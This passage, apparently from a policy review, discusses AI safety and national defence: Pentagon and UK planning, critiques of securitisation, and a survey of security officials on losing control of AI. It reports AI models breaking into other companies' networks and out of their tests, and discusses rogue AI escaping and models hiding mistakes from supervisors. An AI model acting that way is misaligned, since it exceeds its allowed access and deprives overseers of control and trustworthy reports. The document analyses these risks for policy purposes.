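- AI identified nearly 400,000 new stable inorganic compounds. At the old rate of about 2,500 a year, that would have taken 160 years.

These are some of AI's most famous successes, so they show how wrong a forecast can be but not how wrong forecasts usually are. Most of the compounds were also only predictions, and somebody still has to make them in a laboratory, find a useful one and turn it into tank armour. According to the paper, AI speeds up science unevenly. That should worry a planner for a different reason, which is that it is hard to know which weapon will become obsolete first.

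AI could also make research much cheaper. Generous and colleagues imagine six mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, who together produce one promising idea a year for breaking a code, at a cost of $1.44 million. They estimate that AI agents could generate and test a thousand new algorithms for a few hundred dollars. At $300, each algorithm would cost 30 cents, so it would be equally good value even if it were almost five million times less likely to succeed than the mathematicians' idea. A country with enough computing power could therefore afford to test even very unlikely ideas.

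The comparison works only where answers are easy to check. Codebreaking is a good example, and so is mathematics, where AI has since proved conjectures that had been open for decades. Generous and colleagues also include new ways of identifying undersea vehicles, but this example is more doubtful because a method that does well on recorded data may still fail at sea. A million bad ideas may also all fail for the same reason.

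They then describe four ways in which deterrence could fail. An enemy might find a technology that stops the United States from striking back. An attacker might use a weapon nobody could trace, such as a disease that takes a long time to show symptoms. AI might turn a minor crisis into a major war before leaders could intervene. Or the attacker might be an AI outside human control, which might not care about retaliation.

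For the first of these, Generous and colleagues suggest keeping many different means of attack ready, so that no single discovery could defeat them all. They admit this could start an arms race. To prepare for a rogue AI, they want researchers to study one in realistic conditions on a machine with no outside connections. They also want better secrecy, because developers now train models on public discussions of how to detect misbehaving AI. Generous and colleagues compare this to handing an enemy the war plans. Finally, they want the government to have dedicated teams and equipment in place before an AI escapes. All of this would need new laws.

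The case for preparing does not depend on a date for superintelligence. The paper opens with AI companies' predictions of superhuman ability, but it says that AI able to harm national security already exists. It also acknowledges that it has no satisfactory response to a world in which small groups can use AI to make powerful weapons, since safeguards on models are brittle and the United States cannot control what other countries release.

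Their main proposal for the national laboratories is an "AI Factory for Defense Science", a computing facility where large numbers of AI agents would look for new threats before an enemy found them. They say no theory can predict what 100,000 agents might discover, so the only way to know is to try. They suspect adversaries are already doing this or soon will be, but call that a guess. The laboratories would benefit from such a project, which is a reason to treat their case for it with some caution. A facility that discovers new threats would also discover new weapons, so a Chinese planner who learned of it would probably see it as part of a race.

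### Britain's promise to consider extreme risks

In its 2022 Defence AI Strategy, the British Ministry of Defence promised to take a broad view of threats, "considering extreme and even existential risks which may arise". The safety researchers Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues say in *The UK Defence AI Strategy* that they gave the ministry feedback on parts of earlier drafts and that this commitment reflects their recommendations. They worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and two academic research centres. Their account doesn't show what the ministry would have written without them, but it is evidence that a few outsiders could get the ministry to consider their advice.

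The promise mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, so it is broad enough to cover both but did not require the ministry to plan for either. Whittlestone and colleagues welcomed the wording but could not tell how the ministry would make sure someone noticed such a risk. They suggested an advisory panel on extreme risks from AI in defence, with specialists in those risks and in policy foresight, because finding these dangers may take different skills from finding everyday faults.

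More concretely, the strategy promised that the ministry would develop new ways to test AI and talk to potential adversaries about using it safely. But the ministry also wanted to adopt AI quickly and expected to keep applying its existing safety rules. Whittlestone and colleagues thought those rules would often be inadequate for modern AI, and asked the ministry to say when the risks of using AI would outweigh the benefits. They also recommended hiring experts in AI safety, not just people who could build AI systems.

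They proposed using the "three lines" model from private companies to make clear who was responsible. The team that runs a system manages its risks, a second group oversees that team, and a third provides independent assurance. For example, if a logistics unit used AI to route supplies, the unit would look for faults, a central risk office would check how it did so, and auditors would examine both. This is ordinary good management, but it would help with a superintelligence only if someone on one of the three lines knew what to look for, so the advisory panel matters more.

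### The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee

The US Congress has been more specific, and named the officials who must prepare for AGI. Its annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets policy for the Pentagon. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), which became law on 18 December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. An earlier bill had called it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. The two chambers' compromise version, which DefenseScoop described in *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, no longer had AGI in the committee's name but still included it in the committee's tasks.

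The Pentagon's deputy secretary chairs the committee jointly with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Its other members include the second-in-command of each armed service, the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance, and the head of what is now the Super Intelligence Office. The law reserves no seat for a frontier developer or an independent safety researcher, although the secretary can add people from defence innovation centres. The committee has six tasks:

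- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that now exists, including AGI;
- forecast how current and emerging technologies might lead to AGI;
- assess how adversaries might use AI and whether they are pursuing AGI;
- work out how advanced AI would affect the Pentagon's networks and future commanders;
- draw up a strategy for adopting and overseeing AI, including ways for people to override it;
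- develop defences against an enemy's use of advanced AI.

The section does not mention superintelligence, but the first task is broad enough to cover it. The committee must meet at least once every three months. The deputy secretary must report the committee's findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee then has 11 months to act on the findings before it expires on 31 December 2027.

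There is no public sign that the committee has met. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, had found no evidence by 30 June that the Pentagon had set it up, and no public announcement since appears to have settled the question. That does not prove the Pentagon missed the deadline, because the law doesn't require it to tell anyone. But even a committee that started on time might have met only three or four times before its report was due.

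Congress also gave the committee no staff or budget. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will send subordinates, who will write something that satisfies Congress and leave the difficult disagreements for later. The Pentagon's office for overseeing the responsible use of AI is short of staff too. It had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. A separate team, under section 1533 of the same act, has until January 2028 to finish assessing the major AI systems the Pentagon already uses.

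At least one senator has tried to keep the committee's work going. On 3 March 2026 Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, wrote to Pete Hegseth that AI might progress rapidly or slowly and that it was wise "to prepare for a variety of possibilities". He requested a briefing within 60 days. His letter, which his office published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), contains better questions than the law does. He asked whether AI that improves itself could give one country an enduring lead, how the United States would detect that China was close to this, and whether anyone could find a secret Chinese data centre from its power supply, cooling or chip purchases.

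Good answers to Banks's questions would be useful under any of the other proposals. A halt requires ways to find hidden data centres, MAIM depends on knowing when a rival is automating its research, and a country that wants to stay ahead needs to know how far ahead it is. But almost all of the questions are about China, and none covers what the Pentagon would do if an American system escaped control.

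### Whether preparing is a way of not choosing

Promising to prepare for every outcome is politically easy for a minister because it lets developers carry on, keeps allies content, and leaves the hard decision to a successor. But other people may make that decision in the meantime. In January 2026, Hegseth told the Pentagon that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than imperfect alignment. The committee meant to work out how to manage the risks of advanced AI did not have to be set up until April.

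This complaint is a weak objection to the no-regrets measures. A country that protects its networks and investigates AI incidents will benefit whether there is a halt, a race or a stand-off, and will lose very little if superintelligence never comes.

The necessary bets are harder to defend, because some of them conflict. To prepare for a stall, Cass-Beggs and da Mota propose that governments remove regulations that slow AI adoption. To prepare for the Precarious Precipice, they propose that governments agree on limits to adoption. They also suggest putting AI companies under democratic state control before any of them builds a superintelligence, which would stop a chief executive from seizing power but could make it easier for a president to do so. A government can plan for all of these but can't carry them all out at once, so even if it follows the advice to start on the bets as soon as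 possible, it must still choose which ones.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota do make a choice, recommending that nobody develop AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. This is close to the halt MIRI proposes, and a government that accepted it could not also try to develop either one first.

A plan for several outcomes only postpones the decision unless it states in advance what would make the government change course. One participant in Ottawa asked what "objective measures and milestones" to watch for, and the workshop's recommendations include international monitoring with definite triggers, but nobody there said what the triggers should be. A defence ministry might specify, for example, that if two independent evaluators found that a model could do a month of AI research without help, the cabinet would meet within a week to decide whether to back a halt.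 Officials would already have written the case for and against. Ministers could still dispute the test or back down, but they would have to do so openly, having set the standard themselves.

The complaint also matters much less for Canada than for the United States. Canada can choose whether to support a halt, but most of what it can do alone is prepare. The United States could slow frontier AI development now by restraining its own companies, so while it studies the question, it is choosing to let them continue. The steering committee's report would be a good place to state what would change that choice. Section 1535 calls for "measurable goals", but only to guide decisions about resources and budgets.

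## The case against joining AI safety to defence

All four proposals give defence organisations a role, but some critics think the AI safety community should not want their help. One group wants the armed forces to keep their older, stricter safety rules. Another wants decisions about AI to stay under civilian control, and a third refuses all military money.

### Two meanings of safety

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) argues that AI developers and AI safety organisations are weakening the engineering standards that defence already had. Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. She was a safety engineer at OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, when the company was developing risk assessments for its Codex coding tool, according to the AI Now Institute's *How AI safety took a backseat to military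 money*.

In engineering, safety means preventing a system from harming people, the environment or valuable equipment where it is used. A safety standard has to start with a decision about how much harm is acceptable. Khlaaf and West take their model from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project. In their account of his work, risk tolerance is the amount of risk a society will accept, and a risk threshold is the level above which somebody must act. For nuclear power, Starr suggested an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the risk people accept in ordinary life.

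Starr thought that in a democracy experts should only calculate a risk, and elected officials and regulators should decide whether to accept it. He thought a country that let experts decide was behaving like an autocracy. Starr had helped to build the Hiroshima bomb, and he developed these ideas during an arms race with the Soviet Union. Khlaaf and West therefore see no reason why competition with China should exempt AI from the same process.

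Engineers can turn a threshold into a failure rate, using grades called safety integrity levels. At level 1, a protective function may fail up to one in every ten times it is needed. At level 3 the limit is one in 1,000, and at level 4 it is one in 10,000. Suppose an air-defence system has to recognise a friendly aircraft and hold its fire 2,000 times a year. It could make up to 200 mistakes a year at level 1, two a year at level 3, and one every five years at level 4. If a developer says only that its model rarely makes serious errors, an air force can't know which of these rates to expect.

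Khlaaf and West say that developers have borrowed engineering terms and changed their meanings, which they call "safety revisionism". A safety case traditionally shows that a system meets an existing target for one use in one setting, whereas Google DeepMind's safety framework uses safety cases to produce the targets. Other developers make claims, such as that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a failure rate or defining a catastrophe. Red-teaming originally meant staging an attack on an organisation to see whether it noticed and coped. In AI it usually means trying to get harmful answers out of a model, with no particular use in mind.

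An officer who has to approve a system may see the words "safety case" and wrongly assume that the supplier has done the work military standards require. Khlaaf and West's main American example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate generative AI. The task force relied on general tests of what models could do, and was replaced by a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Khlaaf and West also describe how Israeli forces used language models to translate intercepted Arabic, despite evidence that such models handle Arabic poorly, and estimated civilian numbers from mobile phone data that missed children without phones.

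These examples show armed forces using AI without enough testing, but not that the vocabulary of AI safety was the reason. Hegseth didn't need a new definition of a safety case to put speed ahead of alignment. Khlaaf and West suggest a less direct effect, which is plausible but hard to test. In their account, once "safety" had come to mean speculation about future machines, Vice President JD Vance could dismiss it as "hand-wringing" while calling for reliable power plants, even though power plants depend on safety engineering to be reliable.

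Their paper also treats AI safety organisations too much as a single group. The charge of hurrying AI into military service fits some developers but hardly fits MIRI, which wants a halt. The paper's dismissal of misbehaving AI as speculative also looks weak now that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing. In the AI Now Institute's *AI giants work hand in hand with the Pentagon contracts reveal*, Khlaaf now cites those break-ins as a reason not to let the developers design the guardrails. Under the contracts, AI companies were to forecast the risks of future models, including their own, for the Pentagon. She reasonably calls this a conflict of interest.

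The break-ins make it harder to rely on the older methods alone. A failure rate measures how often a system does its job badly, which doesn't cover a model that leaves its task to attack a neighbouring network unasked. Defence would need the old standards for any system it fields, along with new tests for what a model might do outside its assigned role. The seven-feature plan for a central AGI project shows how much the two traditions differ. It requires a safety case before training starts, but a document written then could not be a safety case by Khlaaf and West's definition, because nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do or where anyone will use it.

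They propose that legislatures, courts and civil society decide how many deaths and what hazards are tolerable in each use of AI, and they admit this could take decades. In the meantime, they want armed forces to keep their existing rules for testing equipment. The Pentagon could do that now by refusing to accept a developer's general evaluation in place of tests on the actual task.

### How a prediction could bring itself about

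Securitisation means moving decisions about AI from civilian and commercial bodies to national security ones. Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, treats it as a matter of degree, with the Manhattan Project at one end, energy production somewhere in the middle and the internet near the other. He wrote the essay in March 2025, a week after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared. He objected less to that paper's plan for sabotage than to its assumption that national security bodies would soon play a leading part in AI.

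His argument has four steps:

1. Influential people predict that the security services will soon take a leading role in AI.
2. Companies, think tanks and campaigners who want to stay relevant recast their own proposals in terms of national security.
3. Money, draft policies and public debate shift towards security.
4. The shift seems to confirm the prediction, and people stop asking whether it was a good idea.

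Many of those making the prediction would gain if it came true. Government contracts and secure facilities would make established developers harder for newcomers to displace. Defence technology companies would win more business. Safety advocates might get a hearing from Republicans, who dislike regulating commercial products but might want a strategic weapon to be reliable. Leicht mocks the rush to follow the trend with "Quick, rename the safety institute!", written a month after Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

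Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, made a related argument about China in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concluded that the story of a race with China to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". If American officials believe the story, they will loosen safety rules and put AI into military service faster. China may then decide that it has to race too, which would make the story true.

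Either prediction could come true without the other. The Pentagon could take over much of American AI while China kept treating AI as an industrial tool, or companies could race with China while the Pentagon remained an ordinary customer.

### Whether the predictions were a cause

The essays may have predicted the government's interest without causing it. At least two other things could have produced both: AI was becoming much more capable, and companies were lobbying for contracts and lighter regulation. The kinds of evidence below could help to tell these explanations apart.

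| Evidence | Would suggest the essays mattered | Would suggest they mattered little | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| US officials' statements | New claims after the essays, with officials citing them | The same claims years earlier | Talk of a race dates from 2017, but talk of AGI spread later |
| Pentagon AI budgets | A sharp rise after mid-2024 that other causes don't explain | A rise that began earlier | Large increases came before mid-2024 |
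| Chinese statements and spending | A state push for AGI in response to American talk | No such push, or one that began first | No public sign of a push |

American talk of an AI race began years before the best-known essays on it, such as *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, traces the talk to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would leave America behind China. By 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt wanted Pentagon spending on AI to rise fivefold.

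Talk of AGI in particular did spread after that essay. In September 2024 Senator Richard Blumenthal told a hearing that AGI was "here and now", and in July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill for a Pentagon steering committee on AGI, according to Vandenbroeck. The timing fits the idea that the essay was influential, but the technology alone could have prompted the change, since Biden's officials had begun to worry about AGI after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

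The Trump administration then kept the idea of a race but mostly stopped treating AGI as the goal. Its AI adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". The AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened by declaring a race for global dominance, an idea that Lawfare describes as central to the administration's case for deregulation. Officials seem to have used the parts of the story that suited policies they already wanted.

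Careers are better evidence of the safety community's influence than essays are. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traced the October 2022 chip export controls to a few people who had worked together at a Washington research centre and in the White House. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at Oxford. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had funded some of the think tanks involved. (It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.) So people close to the safety community probably helped move AI policy towards national security, but from inside government and well before *Situational Awareness*.

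The budget figures also weaken the case against the essays. The Pentagon's budget requests for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. *The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026) cites a much steeper rise in the potential value of the Pentagon's AI-related spending, from $269 million in 2022 to $4.3 billion in 2023. Potential value is not money spent, so the two series can't be compared directly. Both rises came too early for *Situational Awareness* to have caused them, though the older story of a race could have contributed. In March 2025, nine months after that essay, Leicht still saw no sign that the Pentagon was hiring leading researchers or buying chips on a large scale.

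The security side of government has moved much faster since then. In 2026 President Trump ordered high-security computing facilities for future systems and put the Director of National Intelligence in charge of a Super Intelligence Force. Leicht has some grounds to say that his warning is coming true. But by then models were also breaking into other organisations' networks, which would have interested any intelligence service regardless of what had been written about AI. Leicht had acknowledged that an outside shock could push governments this way. The outcome also differs from the government takeover that Aschenbrenner predicted.

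China's public plans offer little evidence of a race to AGI. Its AI+ Initiative, the fullest statement of its national strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Transformer found no concerted effort by the Chinese state to centralise computing power, which a serious national AGI project would need. Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that most of the country's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent. However, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want to build AGI, and a secret state project might leave few public traces.

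This evidence supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that the race was largely an American story. It gives less support to his fear that the story will be self-fulfilling, because China has not visibly joined the race after nine years of American talk. That talk may still have done smaller harms that would not show up in budgets, though the example here is a single remark. When the Action Plan came out during a conference in Shanghai, one Chinese participant said its opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

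Better proof would have to come from internal records. Leicht's case would be much stronger if Pentagon officials had used the essays in a memo to justify a programme that intelligence reports gave no reason for, or if Chinese officials had cited American threats when deciding to centralise computing power. Without such records, the most likely account is that the predictions influenced how officials talked about AI and which experts they listened to, but did not create the military's interest in it.

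### Money, secrecy and independence

Alexandra Volokhova and Alex Hernandez-Garcia, AI researchers at the Mila institute in Montreal, want their colleagues to refuse military funding where they can. They are worried about weapons and surveillance, not superintelligence. They use the scholar Michael Rothberg's term "implicated subject" for someone who contributes to a harmful system, or benefits from it, without controlling it. On this view, AI researchers may help make weapons possible even if they would never design one themselves.

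Basic research funding is the most relevant case for AI safety, because it seems to leave scientists free to follow their curiosity. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia rely on a 2024 study in which Widder and colleagues examined the Pentagon's calls for grant proposals between 2007 and 2023. Proposals seemed to do better if they matched the department's objectives, and some calls asked for long-term ties with it or for students trained "for the defense workforce". Without censoring anyone, a funder like this could pay for research on making models obey commanders but not for research on whether anybody should build them.

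Refusing military funding will get harder as military budgets grow. Canada plans to raise defence-related research and development by 85%, with AI as a key sector. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia recommend civilian grants, foundations and crowdfunding instead, but accept that junior and foreign researchers have less freedom to choose. They suggest that scientists who can't avoid military money look for collective ways to "sabotage" military agendas. That advice would give a defence ministry good reason not to fund researchers who follow it.

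Leicht warns that secrecy could let officials dismiss outside experts by saying that they haven't seen what the secret systems can do. If a researcher on a classified network found that a model hides its mistakes from its supervisors, she couldn't publish the result, foreign colleagues couldn't check it, and another developer might release a model with the same fault. Leicht also thinks such arrangements would be very hard to undo once companies and officials depended on them.

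Contact with Chinese researchers is already difficult. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note that the international network of AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions, and that the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist. These barriers arose from rivalry between the two governments. Staying away from defence would not remove them, but military funding could make them worse. A Chinese scientist might risk a spying charge by working with a Pentagon contractor, whereas working with an American university now risks some awkward questions.

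There is much less evidence about public trust. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia note that technology companies used to keep military work quiet because it drew a bad reaction, and that staff have protested against it. This is weak evidence of how the public would see a safety institute with a defence grant. Many safety researchers already depend on a few wealthy donors or on the developers whose models they study, so they would be comparing pressure from defence funders with pressure they already face.

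### What supporters of cooperation reply

Leicht objects to how much control the security services get over AI, and how quickly they get it. Supporters of cooperation say that states were always going to take an interest in AI. The history by Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia supports this, since the Pentagon has funded AI research steadily since the 1960s. Generals were unlikely to ignore machines that can write software and find security flaws, even if safety researchers had kept quiet. But even if military interest was inevitable, military control may not have been. The internet has great strategic value and began as a Pentagon project, yet it ended up mostly in civilian hands.

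They also argue that staying away leaves the work to people who care less about safety. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in early 2026, OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Safety researchers may be harder to replace than a supplier, because few people know how to look for signs that a model is escaping control. If they all refuse, a ministry may go without that expertise. The British Ministry of Defence promised to consider existential risks after outside safety researchers advised it, which suggests that taking part can achieve something.

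This reply could justify almost any job. A better test is whether the person who takes the job can change a decision. A researcher who can stop a deployment, or whose warning must reach a minister, may do a lot of good. If officials can ignore her report, her main contribution may be to give the programme what Khlaaf and West call "a veneer of safety".

The best argument for cooperation is that only a state can deal with some dangers. No research institute can seize smuggled chips, watch a foreign data centre from orbit or catch spies trying to steal a model. MINT Research's literature review *AI in War and by the Military* describes several proposals based on this argument. Zelikow, Cuéllar, Schmidt and Matheny want governments to be able to judge a model's risks for themselves before release, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Harris and Harris go much further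 and call for a government-backed superintelligence project, because they think today's facilities are too exposed to espionage and sabotage.

Some critics accept part of this. Leicht concedes that AI could become capable enough to make government intervention nearly unavoidable. Khlaaf and West want legislatures, not companies, to decide how much risk is acceptable, which requires a more active state. These critics object mainly to letting defence bodies and their suppliers make the decisions.

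Much of the work could be civilian. Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to the science ministry, so a researcher who accepted every objection to military work might still be willing to test models there and publish the results. Spying on foreign data centres has to stay with the intelligence services. But the two jobs can't be entirely separate, because civilian testers need to know which models foreign spies have stolen, and intelligence analysts need to know what those models can do. Someone with a security clearance has to pass that information between them and keep some of it from colleagues.

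## Whether defence practitioners share the fear of losing control

Defence bodies and safety researchers will cooperate more easily if they fear the same danger. Researchers at MIRI fear an AI that nobody can stop, while an intelligence officer's job is mostly to worry about foreign governments. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, asked 111 national security professionals what they expected from advanced AI. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reported that most of them saw a real chance of losing control of AI, but that misuse by adversaries ranked first among the threats.

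### Who answered and what IST asked

IST recruited people through its professional networks and asked them to suggest others. It sent 350 invitations, collected answers from 30 April to 15 July 2026, and offered $150 to anyone who finished the questionnaire, which had more than 70 questions. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, supported the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects experts' predictions, helped develop the questions.

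Of the respondents, 87% had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. They included retired generals, former under secretaries and senior intelligence officials. The term "defence practitioners" is slightly loose, because fewer than half of those with government experience had served in the Defense Department, and technology policy was a more common speciality than defence (55% against 35%).

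In the questions, "AGI-like" meant AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and "ASI-like" meant AI that significantly surpasses people in all domains. A model that outperformed every programmer but fell well below human level at diplomacy would meet neither definition. For each kind of system, respondents gave the years in which they thought the chance of its having arrived would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

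Loss of control had a vaguer definition. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe it only as AI operating outside human control within ten years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a press release on the survey, adds "with no way to regain it". An agent that escaped from a test and was offline a day later would fit the first wording but not the second, so respondents may not all have had the same kind of event in mind.

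### A one-in-three chance, with little agreement

Among respondents, 63% expected AGI-like systems by 2032 and 80% by 2035. The median forecast for superintelligence was 2038, and the median gap between AGI and superintelligence was five years. Twenty respondents thought AGI would never lead to superintelligence.

Respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but hardly any answers were close to that. They clustered towards the low and high ends, with a quarter of respondents putting the chance at 15% or lower and another quarter at 75% or higher. Still, 87% put it at 10% or higher.

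IST's own publicity has misstated this result. The median respondent put the probability of losing control at 33%, but the press release said that 33% of respondents expected it. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), which summarises the launch event, reports that the lead author described respondents as "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control. A median estimate of one in three does not support that description.

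Respondents also disagreed about whether reliable warning signs would come before an AGI-like system, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical. This disagreement should concern anyone whose plan depends on a trigger, as both MIRI's plan and MAIM do.

They were much less worried about mass death than about loss of control. Only 26% saw a 10% or greater chance of AI causing a catastrophe that would kill over 10 million people before 2050. Most put the chance lower, commonly between 1% and 5%, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. Someone who answered 33% for loss of control and 4% for catastrophe must believe that nearly nine in ten losses of control would kill fewer than 10 million people. The loss of control they have in mind is much milder than the one Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

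IST's survey asked how much risk society should accept for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. About a third of respondents (35%) said less than 1%, while 12% would accept 20% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to name a limit. Only 56 people gave definite answers about both the risk of catastrophe and the acceptable limit. Of these, 61% put the risk at or above their limit, with 45% choosing a higher range for the risk than for the limit and 16% choosing the same range. The other 39% chose a lower range for the risk.

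The 61% combines the first two groups, so it can include people who have no reason to object. For example, someone who expects a 2% risk and would accept 4% falls in the same range for both. The 45% is more reliable, and represents about 25 of the 111 participants.

### Misuse by adversaries comes first

Respondents picked the three greatest threats that AI poses to US national security. Of these respondents, 72% chose misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, 51% chose automated disinformation, and 39% chose cybersecurity flaws in AI systems. The same share, 39%, chose "humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems".

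Ceding agency is a slow form of losing control. A headquarters might let AI sort its intelligence reports, then draft its assessments, then recommend its targets, until nobody on the staff could do the work unaided. One respondent worried about "what redundancies AI silently eliminated, and what human skills atrophied". Fearing this is different from fearing a system that copies itself to escape a shutdown, so we cannot infer from the 39% how many practitioners would put a sudden escape in their top three.

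Other answers suggest that the ranking understates the concern about control. When IST asked about military uses of AI, the top worry was that AI would speed up decisions until commanders could not keep up, and 62% put it in their top three. The 42 people who answered the optional questions on nuclear weapons were most afraid of an accident, such as a false warning in a crisis. None of the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity questions was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI that had exceeded its limits.

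These fears are mostly about losing control of a decision. If a duty officer has four minutes to judge a missile warning and simply trusts the machine, people have lost control even though the machine is working as instructed. A rule that gives the officer more time could help, but better alignment might not.

### The lines they would draw

IST also asked which uses of AI should be ruled out to prevent escalation or large-scale harm. Each proposal reported by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues won majority support.

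| Proposed red line | Support |
|---|---|
| Only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI must not autonomously control nuclear command, control and communications | 89% |
| AI must not start military actions that could escalate a conflict between states | 70% |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| No autonomous escalation of operations | 65% |
| No lethal autonomy without human authorisation | 56% |
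| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

US policy already keeps AI out of nuclear launch decisions, so supporters of the first line give up nothing. There is much less agreement on limiting lethal autonomy, which some armed forces want. Bills introduced in Congress in 2026 would write several of these limits into law.

All seven lines restrict what governments do with AI. None would stop a company from automating its research or training a superintelligence. The survey's closest question to that subject was about which kind of AI should be the priority for developers. Only 10% chose systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly what the frontier developers are trying to build.

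### Who is missing from the sample

IST did not choose its respondents at random, and 93% of them had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Defence officials who think AI is mostly hype were unlikely to be invited and perhaps even less likely to accept. All the respondents were based in the United States, so the results are weak evidence of what officials think in other countries, such as the United Kingdom, Japan and especially China.

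The 61% figure also comes from only 56 people. Even if they had been a random sample, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way, so the true share could be below half. All respondents saw the options in the same order, which may have favoured those near the top of each list.

The survey's wording may have pushed some answers up. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who objected to an earlier poll of AI researchers because asking people for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an extinction threat. The same objection could be made to IST's question about how much catastrophe to accept. The Future of Life Institute's support for the survey is a good reason to read the questions carefully, but misuse would probably not have come so far ahead if the survey had merely echoed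 the institute's campaign.

The survey's timing could have shifted the answers either way. IST began collecting them soon after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking ability, which may have made misuse seem more urgent. IST stopped shortly before the disclosures of July and August that frontier models had broken out of their tests, so respondents might well give higher odds of losing control today.

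### How AI experts answer similar questions

The best comparison is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly polls AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. Two of the panel's rounds overlapped with IST's survey. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers AGI, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers catastrophe.

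| | Practitioners | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as AGI | Human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | A product that outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of tasks in every non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost |
| Median year for AGI | 2032 | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| What counts as a catastrophe | More than 10 million deaths | The death of more than 10% of humanity within five years |
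| Chance that AI causes one by 2050 | Below 5% for most respondents | Median of 1% if AI progresses slowly, 5% if it progresses rapidly |

Some of the 18-year gap over AGI comes from the wording. The experts were forecasting when most of their own panel would agree that AGI existed, which could happen years after a system first reached human level. The practitioners' earlier date also looks less odd because the experts have been too cautious about the near future. They expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. One model had already reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, before that round of the survey closed.

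The AI experts seem more worried about catastrophe than the practitioners. In the experts' rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, which is fairly close to what the practitioners expect. The median expert gives a 5% chance in that scenario of an event that kills 10% of humanity, or over 800 million people. Any such event would also meet IST's threshold of 10 million deaths, to which most practitioners gave less than 5%. The panel's published results include no question about loss of control as such, so the practitioners' 33% can't be compared with an expert figure.

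The closest match on priorities is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 and also asked for their top three concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks led with 26.8%, followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). These percentages are lower than the practitioners' partly because the experts chose from a list of 24 risks, so only the order is worth comparing. Like the practitioners, the AI experts put misuse first. The main difference is concentration of power, which has no counterpart among the practitioners' four leading threats.

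AI specialists and defence officials therefore do not divide neatly into one camp that fears AI and another that fears the enemy. Treating loss of control as the top concern is characteristic of one part of the AI safety community, and neither group of AI experts was chosen to represent that community. The groups also overlap, since Tkeshelashvili, who led the IST survey, is listed as a contributor to the study by Saeri and colleagues.

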